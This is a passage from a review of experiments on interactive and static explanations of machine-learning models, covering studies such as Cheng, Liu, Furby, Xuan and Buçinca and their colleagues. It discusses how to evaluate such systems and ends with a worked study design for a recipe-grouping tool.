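| Static with bar chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Interactive with bar chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues report that interactive displays added 2.06 correct answers and 4.75 minutes compared with static ones. Both figures seem too high because the analysis apparently counts the control group as static users. Its baseline score of 4.88 lies between the scores of the control group and the static group without a chart. Comparing each interactive display with its own static version gives 1.5 to 1.8 more correct answers and a little over four extra minutes.

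This is still a strong result, about five standard errors from zero. The rise in participants' ratings of their own understanding is less secure, shrinking from 0.51 points on a seven-point scale to less than 0.4, which is borderline significant. Cheng and colleagues also write that all four displays beat the control, but in their table the static display without a chart did not beat it significantly.

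Participants decided how long to spend, so part of the gain may come from the extra time. They may also have been able to use the displays during the quiz, since Cheng and colleagues describe the time as spent "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions". If so, a participant with the interactive version could answer a question about raising an attribute from 40 to 70 by trying both values. Her score would then show that the tool is good for looking things up, but not that she had formed a better mental model.

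Interaction helped people with and without a degree about equally, and the benefit didn't clearly depend on technical literacy. None of the displays changed how much participants trusted the algorithm. This may be because many objected in their comments to any algorithm deciding on admissions, and explaining how the algorithm works doesn't address that objection. One participant called the algorithm reliable but was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision".

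*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) reports a less encouraging result with a similar kind of interaction. In two tasks, online workers predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, or would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a model's prediction, with each feature coloured to show which outcome it pointed to. Participants with the interactive version could also change details such as the defendant's age or number of earlier arrests and see how the prediction changed. In a third task, participants guessed people's professions from short biographies, and the interactive version let them delete words.

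Interactive explanations did not reliably make participants' decisions more accurate. In both tasks about defendants, however, participants were more likely to find the model's help useful when it was interactive.

Participants needed different knowledge to do well in this experiment than in that of Cheng and colleagues, which may be why the results seem to conflict. In the admissions quiz, the algorithm's decision was the right answer by definition, so anything a participant learned about the algorithm could raise her score. In the second experiment, the right answer depended on what the defendant actually did, and the model was often wrong. On release before trial, it was right for 68.4 per cent of defendants of the kind it was trained on, while people without help were right for 60.9 per cent.

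Suppose a participant judges 100 defendants with the help of a model that predicts 68 of them correctly. She can score 68 by copying its predictions, without understanding the model. To do better, most of the predictions she rejects must be wrong, so understanding the model improves her score only if it helps her identify those predictions. If she rejects 20 at random, about 6 of them will be wrong and 14 right, and her score will fall to about 60.

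Liu and colleagues tried to give people a fair chance to do this. They trained the models on defendants older than about 25 and included younger ones in the test, reasoning that people would notice when a learned pattern no longer applied. The model's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for the younger group, and people working with it occasionally did slightly better than the model alone. This gives some support to the premise that people know things that are missing from the data, but interaction did not reliably help them use that knowledge.

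The interactive version may even have misled participants. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues asked which features participants considered important. Those with the interactive version were more likely to focus on age and race, and less likely to identify the features that mattered most to the model. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. This may be because people choose which features to vary, and so test the ones they already suspect. Someone who keeps changing a defendant's age may never find out how much his earlier arrests matter. Participants in the admissions quiz had fewer suspicions to test because the attribute names were hidden.

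The static displays differed too. In the tasks about defendants, Liu and colleagues' static version already showed the direction of each feature's influence, which left less for users to discover. Their interactive version also added a table of numerical weights, so even if users had done better with it, the table could have been the reason rather than the ability to change the inputs.

### Explanations without a way to respond

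Participants in these two experiments could query the model but not correct it. The text classifier by Kulesza and colleagues, described in the last section, offered explanations and also let users correct it, so it can't show what happens when users get only one of the two.

An experiment in *Designing for the Human in the Loop* varied explanation and feedback independently, using a program that sorted emails. Some of the 178 participants saw which features had influenced the program and others didn't. Within each group, some could give no feedback, some could give feedback on whole emails and some on features, which made six conditions.

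The program in this first study was deliberately poor. Letting participants give feedback made them more satisfied, but showing them explanations made them less satisfied. People who saw the program's bad reasons but could do nothing about them were frustrated. In a second study with a better program, participants were generally more satisfied, but explanations without feedback still seemed to lower their trust.

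Participants also had to predict how the program would label an email it had mislabeled earlier. Many of those who could not give feedback thought it would now label the email correctly, although nobody had corrected it. This is a basic error in a mental model, since it concerns whether the program changes at all. Designers of static explanations may therefore need to tell users that the model isn't learning from them.

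### Overriding a concept

In the email program, features were words. Image classifiers have no such ready-made features, and a concept bottleneck model solves this by predicting named concepts before it predicts a label. A model for birds might first estimate the colour of the wings and the shape of the beak, and then name the species from those estimates alone. Its two parts are

concepts = *g*(image), label = *f*(concepts).

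Each concept gets a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). A user who disagrees with a value can replace it, and the program applies *f* again to get a new label. This is called an intervention. Unlike a correction in iBCM, an intervention affects only the current image, so the model makes the same mistake again next time.

For example, suppose *f* multiplies concept A by 3, adds concept B, and predicts "malignant" if the total is above 2. For one picture of a mole, the model estimates A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, so the total is 2.2 and the prediction is "malignant". If a doctor sees that B is absent and sets it to 0, the total falls to 1.8 and the prediction changes to "benign". If she instead sees that A is present and sets it to 1, the total rises to 3.4 and the prediction stays the same.

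The example also shows how a correct intervention can make a prediction worse. If the mole is malignant, the original prediction was right partly because of a mistake about B, and the doctor made the prediction wrong by correcting that mistake. This can't happen if *f* combines the concepts just as a good doctor would, but a trained model may weight them differently.

When Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, a computer replaced wrong concept values with the true ones, and the predictions became more accurate. Nobody had to notice the mistakes or decide what to change. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could get the same benefit.

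In one study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten pictures as either melanoma or a harmless growth. All could change the model's concepts with sliders, and half also had saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced each concept. In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack, the first without help. The model used the cards to estimate concepts such as the total of the player's hand, then suggested a move. Furby and colleagues trained one version whose suggestions were right 98.9 per cent of the time, and another that was right only 81.3 per cent of the time because it had learned from cards with a different design.

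The table shows how often the players' moves matched a published strategy. In the first game, without any suggestions, 74.4 per cent did.

| What players saw | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, concepts and sliders: players who did not use the sliders | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move, concepts and sliders: players who used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |
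| The same with saliency maps: players who did not use the sliders | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| The same with saliency maps: players who used them | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Seeing the concepts helped (*p* = 0.042). Furby and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which checks only for improvement; a two-tailed test would give about 0.08. Players who used the sliders were not significantly more accurate than players who had them but didn't use them (*p* = 0.195). Players chose whether to use the sliders, so even a clear difference might have arisen only because keener players were also better at blackjack.

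It is fairer to compare everyone who had sliders with everyone who saw the same concepts without them, because Furby and colleagues assigned the displays. With the accurate model, players with sliders did worse on average, whether or not they used them. With the inaccurate model, the result depends on how many players used the sliders. Each group had only about 13 players, too few to conclude that sliders do harm, but the study gives no evidence that having them helps.

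The doctors' results were similar. Those who used the sliders were right 78.6 per cent of the time and the others 78.0 per cent (*p* = 0.46). Doctors with saliency maps were right 81.7 per cent of the time and those without 75.0 per cent, but this difference was not significant either.

People intervened too rarely to change the results much. Only 23 of the 52 players with sliders used them, about 60 times in total. Seven of the 12 doctors made 93 changes between them, only 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. People's corrections usually made the concepts more accurate but generally didn't improve the model's final predictions, except with the inaccurate blackjack model. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and its users weight the concepts differently.

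### When people intervene

People also used the sliders to ask questions. Furby and colleagues counted a change as a correction if the user moved a concept once, to a value close to 0 or 1, and counted all other changes, such as moving a slider back and forth, as exploration. Corrections made up only 11 of 84 changes with the accurate blackjack model, but 72 of 159 with the inaccurate one. People therefore used the sliders mainly to query the model when it was right, and both to query and to correct it when it was often wrong.

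People intervened less often as the studies went on, perhaps because they had learned what they wanted to know, or because they had lost interest. The blackjack players provide some evidence for learning. They kept making about two changes per example to concepts the model had got wrong, but made fewer changes to correct ones. Bored players would probably have neglected both. The doctors with saliency maps soon made hardly any changes, while the others slowed down at first but later made more again.

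Furby and colleagues also measured how often people agreed with the model, as a sign of trust. The doctors agreed with it on 81.8 per cent of the pictures where they made no changes. Where they made changes, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6 per cent of the time, which is closer to its accuracy of 70 per cent. Furby and colleagues take this to mean that interventions help people calibrate their trust. But a doctor is more likely to use a slider when she already doubts the diagnosis, so the disagreement may have caused the intervention.

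In blackjack, players agreed with the model more often when they had intervened (86.7 per cent) than when they had not (77.1 per cent). Here, too, part of the difference comes from how agreement was measured. Each intervention can produce a new suggestion, and a player counted as agreeing if her move matched any of the model's suggestions. When players intervened, their moves matched the model's last suggestion 83.3 per cent of the time and its first suggestion 76.7 per cent of the time, a difference of only four moves.

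Players relied far too little on the accurate model, following it 80.1 per cent of the time although it was nearly always right. They followed the inaccurate model 74.6 per cent of the time. Furby and colleagues overstate the gap between how often players followed the inaccurate model and how often it was right, because they use the accuracy of its concepts instead of the accuracy of its suggested moves.

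Two other experiments that Furby and colleagues describe suggest when corrections help. Nguyen and colleagues let some participants choose which parts of a photograph a classifier used, while others saw its fixed predictions. The two groups' accuracy differed by less than a percentage point (73.57 and 72.68 per cent), and participants often agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong. Mysore and colleagues let people edit the concepts that a recommendation program used to describe their interests, and the recommendations became 20 to 47 per cent more accurate. People know their own interests better than a recommendation program does, but they may have no information about a photograph that the classifier lacks.

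### Exploring a collection of explanations

All of these experiments concern one prediction at a time. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) studied people who have to check thousands of explanations. The participants were 16 researchers and developers with experience in machine learning. The explanations came from a vision-language model, which gives written answers to questions about pictures, and other programs had already scored each explanation for quality.

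The interactive tool, also called ExCritique, placed the examples on a map and showed how the scores were distributed. Users could select a range of scores, see which examples remained, and open one to check how the program had calculated its scores. The comparison tool was a kind of spreadsheet that users could sort, but they could not filter it or select examples from a chart. Because both tools contained the same types of information, including the calculations, this experiment was a better test of interaction than Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the interactive version had extra information.

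One of the scores, contrastiveness, measures how strongly an explanation supports the model's answer rather than the alternatives. In one example, the model was asked how a cow and some sheep in a picture were related. It answered that they lived in symbiosis, but its explanation also mentioned competition. The scoring program gave the explanation a probability of 0.915 of supporting symbiosis and 0.995 of supporting competition, so its contrastiveness score was 0.915/(0.915 + 0.995), or 0.48. That score gives users good reason to doubt the explanation. But the same explanation scored a perfect 1.0 for mentioning relevant things in the picture, because it named the cow and the sheep. A user who sees only the scores can't tell which one to believe.

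Every participant used each tool for ten minutes and tried to find as many bad explanations or doubtful scores as possible. They reported an average of 2.44 problems when using ExCritique and 1.69 when using the spreadsheet (*p* = 0.04). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.04 to 1.47, so the true benefit could be close to zero. Participants opened an average of 6.25 examples with ExCritique and 5.56 with the spreadsheet, which is not a significant difference.

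Hossain and colleagues did not check whether the reported problems were real. A tool that makes strange combinations of scores easy to find will lead users to more examples that look suspicious. This is useful if the suspicions are right, but the number of suspicions would also rise if the tool made people suspect good explanations. An independent expert could have checked this by judging the reported examples without knowing which tool each came from.

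Participants said they better understood the quality of the explanations (*p* = 0.015) and how well the automatic scores worked (*p* = 0.011) with ExCritique. Neither result would be significant after a standard correction for five tests. The other three ratings, for efficiency, the transparency of the scores and trust in them, did not differ significantly. Usability was slightly lower with ExCritique (69.7 points compared with 72.5), and the reported workload was almost the same. Some participants found the map cluttered, and some preferred the spreadsheet for studying a single example.

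### Asking questions in a conversation

With a map or a slider, users have to know where to look. Conversational systems let them ask questions in ordinary language instead. One such system, TalkToModel, translates each question into an analysis of the model and returns the result. Such answers may not help a user who has misread the explanation she already has, a problem that *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) investigated.

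They began by interviewing nine people about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. The participants saw three kinds of explanation for the same applicant:

- Feature importance shows how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered the score.
- A counterfactual gives the smallest changes that would produce a better score.
- An ICE (individual conditional expectation) curve shows how the score would change if one fact varied and the rest stayed the same.

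Each kind of explanation answers some questions but not others. Feature importances can show that the number of loans lowered an applicant's score, but not whether he should have more loans or fewer, because the best number may lie in the middle. Four of the nine participants nevertheless inferred the direction of a change from the importances. All nine tried to judge from the shape of the curves which fact had mattered most, though the curves can't show that. Participants read the displayed information correctly, but when it didn't contain the answer, they made one up from their own assumptions.

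More information did not reliably correct this. When Xuan and colleagues showed all three explanations side by side, participants often kept to their favourite and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered each question with the right kind of explanation didn't reliably help either, because it never told users how they had misread the first explanation. One participant read the feature importances and still insisted on using the curves to judge importance.

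The team therefore built a chatbot called the Explanation Navigator. When a user asks a question that her current explanation can't answer, the chatbot tells her why and then provides an explanation that can. For example, if she is looking at a curve and asks which fact mattered most, the chatbot tells her that the curve varies one fact at a time and does not compare them. It then shows her the feature importances.

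In the main experiment, 316 people saw either feature importances or ICE curves. For each type, one group had only the explanation and a brief note on what it showed, a second could also question a chatbot that stated the explanation's limits, and a third had the full Explanation Navigator. Participants with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, using the same type of explanation but without the chatbot. Four of the questions had an answer in the explanation. For the other six, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

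| Questions answered correctly | Explanation only | Chatbot that states limits | Full Explanation Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, answer available | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature importance, cannot tell | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, cannot tell | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Average time for the whole study | 10.1 minutes | 15.7 minutes | 16.2 minutes |

The gains on the unanswerable questions, 37 and 44 percentage points, are the largest in any of these experiments. Participants did not have the chatbot during the test, so they could not look up the answers, as they may have been able to do in the admissions quiz.

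There is a simpler way to get a good score, though. Someone who always chose "cannot tell" would get 60 per cent overall, more than the average participant who had only the explanation. Most questions that participants asked the chatbot were ones their explanation couldn't answer, so they had heard this many times before the test. If they had merely learned to say "cannot tell" more often, they should have done worse on the questions that did have answers. But with the full Explanation Navigator they did about 13 points better on those too, for both types of explanation. They must have learned something about what the explanations mean. (The overall scores that Xuan and colleagues print for feature importance are four or five points higher than the figures in the table imply in two of the three groups, but this does not affect the comparison.)

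It is less clear that participants needed a conversation to learn the explanation's limits. The people with only the explanation never received a list of its limits, so the experiment doesn't show whether a printed list would have worked as well. Xuan and colleagues argue that a full list would be long and that users would not know which limits matter to them. This is plausible for a complicated method, but the test covered only a few kinds of question, and a short paragraph could have addressed them all. No group had the second explanation without the statement of limits either, so the evidence that the second explanation alone is not enough comes from the nine interviews. The groups with a chatbot also had to think of questions and spent about six more minutes on the study, which may have helped them regardless of what the chatbot said.

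The test measured whether people understood the explanation, which is only part of understanding the model. Someone may know that a curve can't show importance and still be unable to predict the next applicant's score.

### Understanding, decisions, reliance and satisfaction

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how much it helps them. Liu and colleagues' participants found interactive help more useful, although it didn't reliably improve their decisions. Among Xuan and colleagues' participants who saw feature importances, those who also learned about the explanation's limits understood it better than those who saw only the explanation, but rated it as less detailed because they had noticed what was missing. Participants with the full Explanation Navigator gave higher ratings for detail than those who learned only about the limits. Ratings of how easy the explanations were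 to understand did not differ significantly between groups.

The table therefore lists these outcomes separately. It compares the interactive version with the static one unless otherwise noted, and a dash means there is no comparable result.

| Experiment | Measured understanding | Quality of decisions | Reliance or trust | Satisfaction and other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues: changing inputs | 1.5 to 1.8 more correct answers out of 12 | – | No change in trust | Own understanding rated slightly higher |
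| Liu and colleagues: changing inputs | Less likely to identify the model's important features (exploratory) | No reliable improvement | More mistakes when disagreeing with the model | Help rated more useful in two of three tasks |
| *Designing for the Human in the Loop*: giving feedback | Without feedback, many wrongly expected the program to correct itself | – | Explanations without feedback seemed to lower trust | Higher with feedback, lower with explanations |
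| Furby and colleagues: overriding concepts | – | No significant improvement from using sliders | More agreement in blackjack, less among doctors, but users chose when to intervene | Little difference between displays |
| Hossain and colleagues: exploring a collection | – | 0.75 more problems reported, not checked | No significant change in trust | Own understanding rated higher, usability similar |
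| Xuan and colleagues: conversation | 37 to 44 points better at recognising what an explanation can't show | – | – | Ease unchanged, full version rated more useful than limits alone |

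## How to evaluate a system that explains and takes corrections

The table comparing these experiments has many gaps because each team chose its own task and measures. Anyone who tests a new system has to make the same choices and, if the system is interactive, separate the effect of interaction from the effects of extra information and time.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. (This is the Kim who developed BCM.)

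- In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task or part of it. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help. This is expensive, but it tests the system's actual purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the system's explanations with ones that people write for each other.
- In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that needs no special training. This makes larger experiments affordable, and it suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best in a hurry.
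- In a functionally grounded evaluation, nobody takes part. The researcher measures a formal property that stands in for the quality of an explanation, such as the number of features in each subspace.

The recipe experiment was human-grounded. Kim's study of twelve teachers was closer to a real application, because the teachers explored real students' programs, though for an imaginary class.

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend the functional level mainly for types of models that have already done well in experiments with people. Otherwise a researcher may spend years shortening subspaces without knowing whether shorter subspaces help people.

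### What each measure can show

| Measure | What the participant does | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's output for a new item | She can anticipate the model | Whether she would notice its mistakes |
| Predicting the effect of a change | Says how the output would differ if an input or part of the model changed | She knows what the model responds to | Whether the change would be an improvement |
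| Decision accuracy | Makes a decision with the model's help | She and the model do well together | Whether she understands the model or just copies it |
| Appropriate reliance | Follows or rejects advice that may be wrong | She can tell good advice from bad | Whether she knows the model or only the subject |
| Retention | Repeats a test later, without the tool | She has learned something lasting | Whether the tool helps while she is using it |
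| Satisfaction | Rates the system | She likes it | Whether it helps her |

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a test of whether people can predict the effect of a change. Participants see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then say what would have to change to produce a different output. For a system like iBCM, evaluators can also ask about changes to the model, such as which cards would move if a user marked shape as important.

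A good score on one measure does not guarantee a good score on another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and only some participants could see its weights. Every version showed the same predicted price for each apartment, so any difference between the groups came from the presentation.

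In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its prices. But they did not follow it more closely than other participants, although its estimates were better than theirs. People who could see the weights were also worse at correcting the model when it overpriced two unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

The likely reason is that the weights gave people too much to look at. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected these mistakes better in an experiment where they made their own estimates before seeing the model. The order of the questions can therefore change the result of an evaluation.

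People may also learn from the test itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's (2018) thesis, *Design and Empirical Evaluation of Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes a version in which participants estimated an apartment's price, saw the model's price and revised their estimate before moving on to the next apartment. Their initial estimates began to change as they learned from the model, and came closest to its prices when it had two features and visible weights. A final test should therefore give no feedback until the participant has answered every question.

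### When ratings and performance diverge

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared people's opinions of explanations with how well they used them. The team included Elena Glassman, who had worked on iBCM. Participants looked at photographs of food and considered whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave as its explanation either four plates it considered similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

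In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. They were right 64 per cent of the time with either explanation, and 62 per cent said they would prefer to use the AI that showed similar plates. In a second experiment, 65 people made the judgement themselves after seeing the AI's answer and explanation. Of these, 63 per cent preferred the list of ingredients, and 65 per cent trusted it more. The table shows how often the second group answered correctly.

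| Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar plates | 78% | 63% | 74% |
| List of ingredients | 81% | 48% | 73% |

The AI was right three times in four, so the overall figure for similar plates is 0.75 × 78 + 0.25 × 63, or 74 per cent. The overall figures are almost the same, but people followed the AI's wrong answers 37 per cent of the time with similar plates and 52 per cent of the time with ingredients. They preferred and trusted the ingredients, even though that explanation made them worse at noticing mistakes. The pictures of similar plates could make a mistake easy to see, as when the AI showed sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce for a plate of churros with chocolate.

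Each participant saw only three wrong answers with each explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suggest that people who have to predict the AI must study its explanations, while people who make their own decisions can ignore them. This fits a study in which 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction experiment, perhaps because talking made them pay attention to the explanations. Thinking aloud is a common way to study how people use a system, but it may change how they use it.

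The prediction experiment also shows why a forward simulation test needs a baseline. Participants could see the true fat content of each plate. A participant who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have matched the AI about 75 per cent of the time, more often than the average participant did.

Reliance can also rise without better understanding. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) observed whether people let the AI decide, rather than asking whether they trusted it. Their 236 participants estimated Dutch house prices. One group saw no explanations, another saw feature importances, and the other two saw counterfactuals for a price 50,000 lower. A point counterfactual gives one value for each feature, such as a living area of 95 square metres, while an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 90 to 100.

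When they could see the AI's price and explanation, the interval group estimated the true prices more accurately than the group without explanations. They later chose more often to let the AI estimate a price for them, at least when they could see all the features of the house. But no group was significantly better than another at predicting the AI's price from the features alone.

Participants could see the AI's price while making their estimates, so the interval group may have been more accurate because it stayed closer to that price. Röber and colleagues treat the greater accuracy as a sign of understanding. The study also can't show whether the extra reliance was appropriate, because the team did not vary the AI's accuracy. They found no significant differences between the three types of explanation, yet they call interval explanations clearly superior to the others.

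Ratings are even harder to interpret without a comparison group. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, asked 20 people to rate the explanations in a program for building models without writing code. The ratings were high, and the team concluded that the explanations had made people more confident and made the system seem more predictable. But every participant had the explanations, so nobody knows what the ratings would have been without them.

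### Separating interaction from what comes with it

Suppose people who correct a model score ten points higher on a prediction test than people who read a printed explanation. Making corrections may have taught them how the model works, but the higher score could also come from seeing more examples or spending longer on the task. Their corrections may also have made the model easier to predict. If a model groups cards by a mixture of colour and shape, and a user changes it to group by shape alone, she can predict the changed model almost perfectly without having understood the original.

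One control is to give every participant the same information, as Hossain and colleagues largely did when they compared ExCritique with a spreadsheet. If a booklet can't answer every what-if question, the researcher can run a pilot to find the most common ones and print the answers for everyone.

Another control is to give everyone the same amount of time, which shows whether a minute of interaction teaches more than a minute of reading. But an interactive system may help mainly because people are willing to use it for longer, and a fixed time limit would hide that benefit. To measure it, the researcher also needs to run the experiment without a limit and let people stop when they like.

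A yoked participant watches a recording of another person's session without acting, so she sees the same screens for the same length of time and ends with the same model. This controls for both information and time. *Self-controlled practice and nudging during structural learning of a novel control interface* explains how to interpret the result when active learners do better than people who had no control over their practice. If yoked participants do as well as the active ones, the benefit came from the material the active ones chose. If they do worse, making the choices also helped.

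Psychologists have used this method to study how people learn categories. Markant and Gureckis found in *Category Learning Through Active Sampling* that people learned faster when they chose which examples to ask about. The benefit depended on making the choices as well as on the examples. In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, they report that the results also depended on the structure of the categories. MacDonald and Frank replicated the advantage of active learning.

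Choosing does not always help, however. In *Word learning from a tablet app*, toddlers who heard the names of objects that another child had chosen (the yoked group) learned words better than toddlers who chose for themselves. The children who chose responded faster at the start of a test with familiar objects, but probably only because they had already practised tapping the screen. Yoked participants should therefore practise using the test screen before their scores count.

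Yoking is also limited because, as *Do it yourself* shows, watching someone is as informative as acting only if that person tests your hypotheses or more informative ones. A viewer who suspects that shape matters may learn little from watching someone test colour. Pairing people who start with the same guess about the model would reduce this problem.

### Conversations and simulated users

Conversations are harder still to evaluate. Kim and colleagues, in their paper on agentic interpretability, describe the user as "human-entangled-in-the-loop" because her replies help produce the explanation. Researchers can show the same bar chart to a hundred people, but each person who converses with a system will get a different explanation.

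Even experts who went to the same school and work on the same project may prefer different kinds of explanation, and a language model can give a very different answer when a question changes slightly. Researchers therefore can't repeat a conversation exactly or change one thing while keeping everything else the same. They need many people to have their own conversations, because even fifty people who read the same transcript provide evidence about only one conversation. They should report how much the results vary as well as the average.

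Kim and colleagues propose different tests for different goals. If the user wants to learn what counts as a good answer to the model, researchers can ask her to predict its verdicts on new answers. If nobody can query the model's concept directly, they can measure the effect of what she learned, such as whether a chess player's rating improves. If she wants to improve the model, they can compare its performance before and after her changes, probably with a limit on how much else about the model may change. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that another method might improve the model just as much without explaining anything.

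They also suggest using language models as simulated users during development, because this is fast and cheap. Simulated users could hold thousands of conversations and find cases where a chatbot contradicts itself or fails to apply a correction. Developers can also use them to test whether an explanation contains enough information to predict a model's answers, as Mayne and colleagues did.

But researchers can't use simulated users to learn how long people will pay attention or what they will remember a week later. The participants who overlooked the unusual apartments seem to have had too many numbers to read, but a language model may have no difficulty reading that many. A simulated user may also understand another language model's explanation better than a person would. Before relying on them, researchers should check that simulated users rank several versions of a system in the same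 order as real people do.

### A worked design

Suppose a team wants to test a system like iBCM that groups recipes by their ingredients and equipment. The team tells participants that a canteen wants its recipes grouped by the equipment they need, which the starting model does poorly. This gives participants a reason to correct the model and the team a standard for judging the result. The team randomly assigns 240 people to four arms of 60.

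| | Can't correct | Can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Can't explore | Static: reads the explanation | Correct only: changes prototypes and subspaces, then reruns the program |
| Can explore | Explore only: changes a recipe and sees which group it would join | Both |

Everyone sees the prototypes and subspaces and has a booklet that answers the most common questions from a pilot. Participants in the two arms that allow corrections also see the program's messages about conflicts with the data. Each session lasts 20 minutes, and the clock stops while the program regroups the recipes.

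The primary outcome is the score on a held-out prediction test. The team takes away the tools and shows all participants the prototypes and subspaces of the same new model, which nobody has corrected. Participants then assign 24 new recipes to its groups. Because everyone uses the same model, no one benefits from having simplified her own. The test measures whether people have learned how the system works, rather than how well they remember one grouping.

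The team should choose the recipes so that participants who rely only on their knowledge of food would get about half of them wrong. It should also leave out recipes that the program puts in different groups from run to run. Participants get no feedback, and they take a similar test a week later to measure retention.

Participants also predict the effect of corrections that the team has already tried. To measure reliance, the team shows them some of the program's placements, good and bad, and asks which to accept. After these tasks, participants rate the system.

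**Checking the corrected groups.** Participants may understand the system well and still make its groups worse, so two cooks who have not seen the program's groups sort 200 other recipes by equipment. The team compares the cooks' groups with each corrected model's groups using the Rand index, the share of recipe pairs that are together in both groupings or apart in both. Suppose the cooks put recipes A and B in one group and C and D in another, while the program puts A, B and C together and D alone. The two groupings match on three of the six pairs (AB, AD and BD), so the index is 0.5.

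Poursabzi-Sangdeh used the Rand index and two similar scores in a study of 40 people who labelled bills from the US Congress. As a separate check, she asked online workers to choose the best and worst labels for individual bills.

The recipe team should compare the corrected models with the starting model and with random restarts. It should decide in advance how large a loss counts as harm, such as 0.05 on the Rand index. To rule out harm, the confidence interval for the difference would have to exclude a loss of that size, so a non-significant difference would not be enough.

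**Analysis.** For participant *i* and recipe *j*, the team estimates

log odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁*E(i)* + β₂*C(i)* + β₃*E(i)C(i)* + *u(i)* + *v(j)*.

*E* is 1 for people who can explore and *C* is 1 for people who can correct. The terms *u* and *v* allow for differences between people and between recipes. β₁ is the effect of exploring without correcting, β₂ is the effect of correcting without exploring, and β₃ is the difference between the effect of doing both and the sum of those two effects.

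The term *u* matters because, as in the recipe experiment, each person gives several answers, here 24. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,440 answers in each arm are equivalent to about 436 independent ones (1,440/(1 + 23 × 0.1)). With scores of around 70 per cent, the standard error of the difference between two arms is then 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.7 if the team treated all the answers as independent.

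With 60 people per arm, the team would detect a true ten-point difference between two arms about nine times in ten. It would detect an extra ten-point benefit from combining the tools only about six times in ten, so a non-significant β₃ would be weak evidence that there is no such benefit.

The team should also report the results as percentages, because few readers could work out from a coefficient or a change in odds how many more people chose the AI. In Röber and colleagues' model, for example, interval explanations have a coefficient of 3.989, which means they multiplied the odds of choosing the AI by about 54.

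**Follow-up with yoked participants.** If the arm with both tools beats the static arm, the team can show recordings of that arm's sessions to new participants and give them the same test. The team should also recruit new people to use both tools, so that the viewers have a comparison group from the same period. If the viewers do as well as the new tool users, a recording of a good session could teach future users how the system works, though they would still need the tools to make their own corrections.
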